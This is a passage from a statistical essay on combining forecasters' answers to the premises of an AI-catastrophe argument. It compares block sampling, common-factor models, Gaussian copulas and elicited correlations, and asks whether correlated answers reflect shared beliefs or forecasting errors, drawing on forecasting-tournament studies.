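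Block sampling can use some incomplete rows. Wallace's row, for example, could still supply the pair of alignment difficulty (30%) and disempowerment (75%). The method also leaves each person's answers within a block unchanged and doesn't require a formula for how they vary together. Its weakness is that it keeps links within a block in full and drops links between blocks entirely, even if they are about equally strong.

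Bates's "truncated" model was a partial case of block sampling, because multiplying each person's answers to two merged premises and then drawing from the products is the same as drawing one person and using their answers to both.

He merged premises because the events they describe might be linked. An AI that disempowers humanity might be so closely tied to a bad outcome that nobody should sample the two separately, and using an AGI for any real task might automatically give it access to powerful resources. The correlation objection is that forecasters may be optimistic or pessimistic about the whole argument. The truncated model avoids separate sampling for only two of the fifteen pairs of premises, and neither pair includes the alignment premise.

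His check answers a narrow version of the objection, that the two pairs he merged might be producing the low results by themselves. A full test would merge all six premises, which he effectively did later by multiplying each respondent's own answers.

### One pessimism score for each person

The objection to Bates suggested a single cause, a general tendency to be optimistic or pessimistic. A common-factor model turns that idea into an equation. For person i and premise k,

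log(pᵢₖ / (1 − pᵢₖ)) = μₖ + λₖzᵢ + eᵢₖ

The left side is the log odds of the person's answer. μₖ is the average log odds for the premise, and zᵢ is the person's general pessimism, scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the panel. The loading λₖ measures how strongly that pessimism affects answers to premise k. The noise term eᵢₖ is whatever is particular to this person's view of this premise. The model treats the noise as independent from one premise to the next, so all the correlation between premises comes from z.

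Each person's pessimism score, z, can't be observed directly, so fitting software usually estimates it iteratively. The software starts with a guess at the loadings, estimates each person's z from their answers, uses those estimates to improve the averages, loadings and noise levels, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. If both the pessimism scores and the noise follow normal distributions, this finds the parameters that make the observed answers most likely.

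To simulate a new forecaster, the analyst draws one z and six separate noise terms, one for each premise. Suppose one premise has an average log odds of 0 and a loading of 1. A simulated person with z = 1 and noise of −0.2 has log odds of 0.8, or a probability of 69%. On another premise, with an average of 1 and a loading of 0.5, the same person with noise of 0.3 has log odds of 1.8, or 86%. The analyst multiplies the six probabilities, then starts again with a new person. Thousands of rounds give a smooth distribution of products, while whole-forecaster sampling gives only ten possible values.

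The model also handles missing answers. It estimates a person's pessimism from the answers they gave, then predicts the missing one from that estimate plus noise. Wallace's very low answer on timelines and very high answer on high-impact failures push the estimate in opposite directions, and his answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment are fairly close to average. The model would probably place him near the middle and predict a roughly typical catastrophe answer, with wide uncertainty. It can also use Anon 2's "above 80%", by calculating the probability of an answer in that range.

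Fitting a normal distribution to the log odds has two problems with Carlsmith's panel, though. The first is that Thorstad's 0.1% on alignment difficulty, a log odds of −6.9, accounts for about 77% of the variation in that column's log odds. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so a model that allows for one extreme sceptic must also allow for equally extreme pessimists. A normal curve fitted to the ten answers puts more than a fifth of simulated forecasters above 80%, although none of the ten actual answers is above 80%. It also lowers the column's average from 51% to about 44%. Comparing the simulated mean with 5.6% would then mix the effect of correlation with the effect of changing the answers.

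A single factor also can't reproduce every pattern of correlations. The covariance the model implies between two premises is the product of their loadings. Timelines and incentives are both positively correlated with alignment difficulty in the table, so a model that reproduces those two correlations must give all three loadings the same sign. It then implies a positive correlation between timelines and incentives, but their correlation in the table is −0.41. A second factor could fix this, perhaps one for how transformative people expect the technology to be, but ten rows are too few to interpret it.

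### Copulas and reordering

A copula models how answers line up by rank, so it leaves the columns unchanged. Sklar's theorem (1959) guarantees that separate distributions and a copula can together describe any joint distribution, but it doesn't determine which copula is right for a given panel. In *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, Clemen and Reilly (1999) recommend the Gaussian copula, which has the same pattern of dependence as the multivariate normal distribution, and describe how to use it.

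The analyst begins with the rank correlation for every pair of premises, which is the ordinary correlation between people's positions in the two columns. For alignment difficulty and disempowerment it is 0.95. Because the simulation will draw normal values, the analyst converts each rank correlation ρ to the matching normal correlation r:

r = 2 sin(πρ / 6)

This changes the number only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.96. The computer then draws six normal values with the required correlations, finds the percentile of each, and takes the answer at that percentile in the matching premise's column. Suppose it draws 1.0 for alignment difficulty and 0.6 for disempowerment. These values are at the 84th and 73rd percentiles, so with ten answers per column, the computer takes the ninth-lowest answer on alignment difficulty (75%) and the eighth-lowest on disempowerment (80%).

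Each column keeps its original answers in their original proportions. The column averages therefore stay the same, and any change in the mean product comes from the pairing.

Iman and Conover had reached a similar result more directly. Their method came out of work at Sandia Laboratories on how radioactive material might escape from a waste store in bedded salt, where inputs such as the properties of the rock and the time groundwater takes to reach the waste are related. Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, start with independently sampled columns, build a separate table of ranks with roughly the desired correlations, and then rearrange each sampled column to match the rank order of the corresponding column in the table. The journal version is Iman and Conover (1982), *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input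 variables*.

The reordering comes close to the target correlation when there are enough rows, though it doesn't match it exactly. With a target of 0.75, the average correlation over 100 trials was 0.724 for samples of 15 and 0.743 for samples of 100. In an application with 15 variables and 100 rows, Iman and Conover found that all 105 pairwise correlations were within 0.04 of their targets. An analyst with 5,000 rounds of independent sampling saved in a spreadsheet could apply this method without drawing new samples.

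Both methods need a set of correlations that can all be true at the same time. For example, if alignment difficulty has a correlation of 0.9 with disempowerment and 0.9 with high-impact failures, the correlation between the last two must be at least 0.62. Correlations calculated from the same complete rows are always consistent, but they may not be if the analyst calculates each one from whoever answered both questions, or asks people to guess them one at a time.

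A Gaussian copula also describes only pairwise relationships that either always rise or always fall. Clemen and Reilly note that it can't represent one that rises and then falls. It also can't represent a pattern that appears only when three premises are considered together, as in the earlier example with four forecasters.

### The most that pairing can do

Sorting each column of Carlsmith's table from lowest to highest and multiplying across each row gives an upper bound on the average product, because it makes the positive dependence as strong as possible. The lowest row then combines Thorstad's 0.1% with the lowest answers to everything else, and the highest row combines the six highest answers, for a product of 54%. The ten products average 16.2%. The real rows average 10.6%, just under half of the way from 5.6% to 16.2%.

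No other pairing of the same answers has a higher mean. The answers from Anon 1 and Lifland show why. Anon 1 gave the higher answers on timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which multiply to 0.648, compared with Lifland's 0.390. Lifland gave the higher answers on the other three premises, which multiply to 0.770, compared with Anon 1's 0.035. Their products across all six premises are therefore 0.648 × 0.035 and 0.390 × 0.770, which add up to 0.32. If one row takes all six higher answers and the other the six lower ones, the products are 0.648 × 0.770 and 0.390 × 0.035, which add up to 0.51.

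The same thing happens with any two rows. Write a₁ and b₁ for the two part-products of one row, and a₂ and b₂ for those of the other, where a₁ is at least a₂ and b₂ is at least b₁. Moving the higher answers together changes the sum by

(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) = (a₁ − a₂)(b₂ − b₁)

Neither bracket is negative, so the sum never falls. Repeating the swap eventually sorts every column in the same order, whatever the starting arrangement.

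The mean also has a lower bound. The geometric mean of the ten products is 1.4% however the answers are paired, and an arithmetic mean can't be lower than the geometric mean of the same numbers. Every pairing of these answers therefore has a mean between 1.4% and 16.2%, though none reaches 1.4%.

These limits assume that the ten answers to each premise are fixed. A different panel could give a mean outside them, and so could a common-factor model, because it generates new answers. The limits are still a useful check on a copula. If a simulation that only rearranges Carlsmith's columns gives a mean of 20%, the code has an error.

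### Fifteen correlations from ten rows

Explicit modelling lets the analyst choose any level of dependence, but a full copula needs fifteen correlations, and the table gives only weak guidance on their values. By the usual approximation, which assumes roughly normal data, a correlation of 0.3 measured on ten people has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. With Bates's 42 respondents, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.55. The correlation of 0.91 between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is estimated more precisely, but its interval still runs from about 0.66 to 0.98.

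One remedy is to use a single correlation for every pair and show how the result changes with it. This is a common-factor model applied to ranks, with the same loading on every premise. For Carlsmith's ten complete rows it gives:

| Normal correlation between every pair of premises | Mean product |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent sampling) | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% |
| 0.3 | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.8% |
| 1 (every column sorted) | 16.2% |

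Each extra 0.1 of correlation adds roughly one percentage point. Readers who think people's answers are only loosely connected can use the second row, and those who think a few broad worldviews determine all the answers can use the rows further down.

The average correlation in the real table is 0.29, but the row for 0.3 gives a mean of 8.7%, below the real mean of 10.6%. This is mostly because the strongest correlation in the real table is between the two premises with the largest disagreement relative to their averages, where correlation has the greatest effect on the product. Using the same correlation for every pair moves some of it to premises where it matters less. A common correlation of about 0.5 reproduces the real mean, but that value is chosen to fit the result and would overstate most of the individual correlations.

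Shrinkage is a compromise between using one correlation for every pair of premises and estimating all fifteen separately. The analyst moves each estimate part of the way towards the average. Moving halfway would lower the correlation between alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 0.91 to 0.60, and raise the one between timelines and incentives from −0.41 to −0.06. This moderates the estimates most likely to be extreme by chance, while still treating some pairs as more closely linked than others. The adjusted correlations also remain mathematically possible as a set, provided the original set was and the average is positive. The right amount of shrinkage is debatable, but with only ten rows of data it should be substantial.

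For a panel this small, it seems more honest to report a range based on one common correlation than a single result from a full copula. The copula would depend on fifteen fitted correlations, and readers couldn't easily see which ones mattered. To preserve the one link that stands out, the analyst can easily keep alignment difficulty and disempowerment in a block and vary the correlation among everything else.

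### Asking people for the correlation

An analyst can also ask experts how strongly the premises are linked. This is most useful when the response table is very small or has many missing answers, or when each premise was answered by a different specialist, so the table can't show how one person's answers vary together.

The evidence on how well people do this is mixed. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking in two experiments and found that simply asking for a correlation was the most accurate. People also found it easier than the alternatives, and unlike some of them, it didn't lead to mathematically inconsistent answers. Training in a method and experience with the variables both helped somewhat.

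The review by Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, is more cautious. It lists several researchers who consider direct questions about correlation unreliable and others who found them accurate, and suggests that direct questions gave accurate answers mainly where the experts knew enough statistics. Clemen and Reilly cite a 1982 paper by Gokhale and Press as showing that people with statistical training can judge a correlation from a scatter plot reasonably well, but Werner and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that even trained statisticians struggle.

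There is more agreement about which formats to avoid. Werner and colleagues report that joint probabilities, such as the chance that two quantities both fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges, were the least accurate format in one comparison and often implied impossible correlations. People tend to overestimate the chance of several things happening together. A crude seven-point verbal scale, from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive", did surprisingly well.

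If we pick two forecasters from the panel at random, what is the chance that the one who gave the higher answer on alignment difficulty also gave the higher answer on disempowerment? A chance of 50% means no association and 100% means a perfect one. Clemen and Reilly point out that this kind of question works best when there is a real population to draw from, and becomes awkward for one-off events such as the extinction of a species. It seems especially suitable for a panel of forecasters because they are a population, even though AI catastrophe is a one-off event. Among the ten people with complete rows (nine reviewers and Carlsmith himself), the same person gave the higher answer on both premises in 40 of the 42 pairs without ties.

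The wording matters because a question about AI and a question about forecasters can have different answers. Werner and colleagues treat dependence as part of an individual expert's beliefs, so experts may disagree about it. Someone asked whether hard alignment makes disempowerment more likely may describe the link between the events, which the conditional probabilities already include. Using that answer to set the copula would count that link twice. The copula should specify how drawing a higher answer on one premise changes the answer drawn for another.

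Even well-worded questions produce large errors. In a pilot study, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students to estimate correlations between the monthly returns of shares and stock indices. The students were off by about 0.25 on average, whichever of three methods they used, and they underestimated the two strongest correlations. Experts might do better, since these students had little experience of finance, but there is no data on the premises about AI comparable to the decades of data on share returns.

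Errors of that size were tolerable in Clemen and Reilly's own example, in which a small airline decides whether to buy a plane. When they changed the correlations by up to 0.25 in every valid combination, the expected profit stayed within 7% of its original value in half of the cases. Carlsmith's estimate is more sensitive to such errors. If someone judged the common correlation to be 0.3 and the truth could be 0.25 higher or lower, the mean could be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. Separate errors in the fifteen pairwise correlations would partly cancel, unless the person tended to underestimate all of them.

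Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Methods*, found that averaging correlation judgements across several experts, or across several ways of asking the same expert, can improve accuracy. A panel organiser could easily add a couple of questions about correlation to a survey and check the averaged answers against the correlations in the response table. If the two differ a lot, the analyst has good reason to widen the range.

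## Whether the correlation is knowledge or error

The commenter who proposed comparing synthetic forecasters with real respondents also asked whether the correlation between people's answers is worth keeping. If it "reflects the structure of the situation", drawing each premise from a different forecaster discards some of the panel's knowledge. If it "mainly reflects reasoning errors", mixing the answers might be an improvement. Bates replied with the results of the comparison but didn't address this question.

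The response table alone can't show whether the correlation reflects knowledge or error, because different reasons can produce the same row. Someone who gives 80% to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment may expect AI to improve very quickly. But they may also give high answers to every question, or have settled on a high overall risk first and picked numbers to match.

### One belief behind several premises

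Suppose half of a panel expects AI to improve very quickly, leaving little time to fix problems, and answers 80% on both alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The other half expects slow progress and answers 20% on both. If the two speeds are equally likely, the right figure is 34%, which comes from keeping each person's answers together, as in the earlier example. Independent sampling gives 25% because half of its rounds combine an answer that assumes fast progress with one that assumes slow progress.

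Beliefs about institutions can have the same effect. Someone who expects governments and companies to respond competently has a reason to give low estimates for both high-impact failures and disempowerment. Bates mentioned a similar mechanism that others had suggested. If AI turns out to be more revolutionary than expected, people will have more reason to deploy it and to expose it to high-impact inputs, and they will find it harder to stop.

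This kind of correlation favours whole-forecaster sampling, or block sampling if the belief affects only some of the premises. The belief can be false, as long as it concerns a single fact that matters for several premises, so that anyone who is wrong about the fact will tend to be wrong about all of them.

Reviewers' written reasons are the most direct evidence. Someone who hasn't seen the numbers could mark which reviewers mention fast progress, and the analyst could check whether those reviewers gave higher answers on both premises. Written reasons aren't conclusive, since people can think of them after choosing a number. A survey could also ask about the speed of progress directly. If beliefs about speed explain the correlation, most of it should disappear among people who agree about the speed.

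### Habits with numbers

Some people write 95% where others with the same view write 80%. One commenter suspected that many survey respondents stay close to 50% because anything else feels overconfident. Suppose someone believes each of six premises is 90% likely but moves every answer halfway towards 50%. They write 70% six times, and the product of their answers falls from 53% to 12%. Someone who believes each premise is 10% likely and hedges in the same way writes 30% each time, which raises the product from one in a million to about one in 1,400.

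Forecasters who hedge give lower answers than others on premises that most people consider likely, and higher answers on premises that most people consider unlikely. Hedging therefore creates a positive correlation between two likely premises but a negative one between a likely premise and an unlikely one. This distinguishes it from a habit of answering high, which creates positive correlations between every pair of premises.

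The format of a question can also change answers greatly. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey of the public in which estimates of the risk of human extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts and practised forecasters, which seems likely. But if people translate "very unlikely" into numbers this inconsistently, two people with the same view could easily give different probabilities for every premise.

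Control questions can reveal such habits. An analyst could ask about unrelated events with known frequencies, such as large volcanic eruptions, and check whether the people with the highest answers on AI also give answers that are too high for these events. The analyst could also reverse the wording of a question. If someone gives disempowerment a 70% chance and some weeks later gives humanity a 50% chance of containing the same problem, their answers add up to 120% instead of 100%. Mixing different people's answers helps only if their habits cancel out across the panel, and correcting the answers is better.

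### Forgetting to condition

The commenter who suspected hedging also thought that some respondents don't condition enough on the earlier premises, even when asked to. This can make two people who agree completely about AI look like an optimist and a pessimist.

Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 50% chance that controlling AI is hard in general. If it is hard, each of six premises is 80% likely, and if it isn't, each is 20% likely. One forecaster treats every true premise as evidence that the problem is hard, while the other answers each question without considering whether the earlier premises were true.

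| Premise | Conditions properly | Doesn't condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 3 | 76% | 50% |
| 4 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | 80% | 50% |
| Product | 13.1% | 1.6% |

One person gives higher probabilities on every premise after the first, so the correlation is entirely due to a mistake. Sampling whole forecasters at least keeps the correct forecaster's answers together, while independent sampling puts some of the mistaken answers into nearly every product.

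To find this mistake, the analyst can ask for a probability both with and without the condition. Carlsmith gives strong incentives 80%, and he gives alignment difficulty 35% given timelines alone and 40% given strong incentives as well. These answers are consistent only if he would give alignment difficulty 15% when incentives are weak, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. If he gave a very different number when asked directly, at least one of his answers would need another look.

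McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used questions of this kind in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their minds about the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues describe these tasks as unusually difficult, so even skilled forecasters may often fail to condition their estimates.

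### Working backwards from a conclusion

Some people may decide on an overall risk first and then choose premise answers that multiply to it. If one person starts from 10% and another from 50%, and each spreads the total evenly over six premises, the first gives each premise 68% and the second gives each 89%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, though neither has thought about any premise on its own.

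Working backwards can also produce a negative correlation. Suppose two people want a total of 10% from two premises. One writes 20% and 50%, and the other writes 50% and 20%. Independent sampling turns the 10% they agree on into a mean of 12.25%. In both examples the total is the only number the person really believes, so the analyst should use stated totals or keep the rows whole.

Randomising the question order would help to detect people who work backwards from an overall risk. Half of the panel could give the overall risk before the premises and the other half after them. If giving the total first changes people's answers to the premises, they are probably adjusting those answers to fit. The analyst could also ask the same people again a few months later. Someone who works backwards will tend to give roughly the same total from different premise answers, whereas someone with settled views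 on the premises will repeat those answers. Repeating the survey would show how much of the correlation comes from passing moods, like the ones that moved Carlsmith's estimate.

Most of Bates's respondents don't seem to have worked backwards from an overall risk estimate to their premise answers, or at least not successfully, since their direct estimates of the risk were typically about ten times what those answers implied. In Carlsmith's table, most totals match the products of the premise answers, but this is only weak evidence of working backwards because the reviewers may have multiplied their answers to get the totals.

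### Worry about other risks

From June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts on particular dangers took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other sources, and tried to persuade one another. The questions about other risks can serve as control questions for the AI estimates. The institute reported that the predictions were "highly correlated across topics". People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons.

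A belief about how quickly AI improves doesn't explain why someone expects nuclear weapons to be used, so part of the correlation seems to come from something more general. That needn't be an error, since someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has good reason to worry about all three risks. The tournament's forecasts of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, would be a better control because those risks depend less on how governments behave.

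Other results from the tournament suggest that the correlation doesn't simply come from a habit of answering high. The people most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. Strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future, and someone who gives high numbers out of habit should do so over any period. These believers may really have had different long-run expectations, or they may have looked for confirming evidence more freely because no result would soon prove them wrong.

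Some evidence also hints at error among the more worried forecasters. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, and strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. But someone can misjudge their peers' forecasts and still be right about AI.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and they were about equally accurate overall. It would therefore be hard to justify attributing the experts' higher answers to generally worse forecasting, though accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy over eighty.

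### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

After the tournament, the institute studied why people disagree so much about AI in particular. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community.

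The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments by the end. A habit of answering low doesn't explain it well either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group gave 88%. The groups therefore agreed on something close to Carlsmith's timelines premise, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100.

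Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after that. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources:

- how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult
- how well society would respond

The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption could lower someone's estimates for several of Carlsmith's premises, because those premises have a deadline of 2070.

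This supports the commenter who proposed Aida and Bjorn and thought that wide gaps between forecasters come from different models of the world. The reasons people gave for changing their minds also support that view. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. That belief about society's response should affect more than one premise. Of the 23 questions that McCaslin and colleagues compared, their superforecasters would learn most about the risk of extinction from the answer to whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response.

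The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. This difference is harder to classify as knowledge or error. The sceptics' doubt may be good judgement, but it is easy to apply badly. Someone who thinks arguments like Carlsmith's fail half the time could reasonably halve the final probability. If they instead halve their probability for each of the six premises, they divide the final probability by 64.

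Both groups in the study also thought that knowing whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk would be highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people trust their peers' reasoning than because they want to conform. Either way, several rows in a response table may partly repeat the same views.

The study didn't measure correlations between premises. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the correlations between its own forecasting questions among the things it would still like to know. It has published the anonymised data, so others could look for them, but the way it chose participants would complicate the analysis, because selecting people with very high and very low totals creates a correlation even if there was none before.

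For example, suppose nine people cover every combination of 20%, 50% and 80% on two premises, so their answers are uncorrelated. Keeping only the people with the three highest and three lowest products gives a correlation of 0.5. An analyst would have to look at the concerned and sceptical groups separately, and with 11 people in each, the results would be very uncertain.

### Mixing answers doesn't correct them

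Even if the correlation is partly error, that alone doesn't justify sampling each premise independently, because independent sampling keeps the biased answers and changes only which answers they are paired with. When the correlation is positive, independent sampling usually lowers the mean risk estimate, even if people's mistakes had already made it too low.

These examples each have two forecasters and six premises, and in all of them the correlation comes entirely from error:

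| Type of error | Correct product | Whole forecasters | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person conditions properly and the other doesn't | 13.1% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| The right answer is always 50%, but one person always says 70% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| The right answer is always 50%, but one person always says 30% and the other 70% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 1.6% |

When one person fails to condition, mixing the answers moves the estimate further from the truth. When one person answers too high, mixing helps somewhat but leaves the estimate three times too high. Independent sampling gets the mean right only when the two people's biases cancel exactly. Even then, its products range from 0.07% to 12%, and this spread reflects the biases rather than real uncertainty about the premises.

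A bias that every forecaster shares may not show up as correlation. If every forecaster answers 10 points too high on every premise, the correlations are the same as if nobody had, so an analyst who looks only for correlation will miss the bias.

It is better to correct the answers and then keep the rows together. Suppose someone's answers to control questions are on average 0.5 too high in log odds. The analyst can subtract 0.5 from the log odds of each premise answer, which turns 75% into 65%. This assumes that the same error affects their answers about AI, but it keeps any correlation that comes from their beliefs. If someone failed to condition, no formula can correct their answers, and the analyst has to ask them again.

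### A larger sample and ideal experts

The commenter who asked about structure and errors also suggested that mixing different people's answers might help by increasing the effective sample size. Mixing does have this benefit if people's answers to different premises are unrelated. Suppose ten people answer six premises, and the standard deviation of the answers to each premise is half their mean. If we multiply each person's six answers and average the ten products, the standard error is 53% of the expected value. If we instead average the answers to each premise and multiply the six averages, as independent sampling effectively does, the standard error falls to 40%.

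In this example, an analyst who kept each forecaster's estimates together would need about 18 forecasters to match the precision that mixing gets from ten. That gain is useful, but far smaller than the million possible combinations might suggest. In Carlsmith's table, independent sampling lowers the mean by 47%. If the correlation there is worth keeping, this drop is a bias, and it is larger than the likely gain in precision.

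Another commenter wondered whether idealised experts might answer the premises independently, with the same spread of answers as the real respondents. That would justify mixing different forecasters' answers, but the commenter wasn't sure it was true, and nobody in the discussion showed that it was.

Ideal experts seem unlikely to give answers that vary independently across premises. Experts who reasoned perfectly from the same evidence would presumably agree, leaving no spread to sample. If they had different evidence, some of it would probably bear on several premises, as evidence about the speed of AI progress does, and their answers would be correlated. The real spread also includes hedging, misread questions and failures to condition on earlier premises, which ideal experts would avoid.
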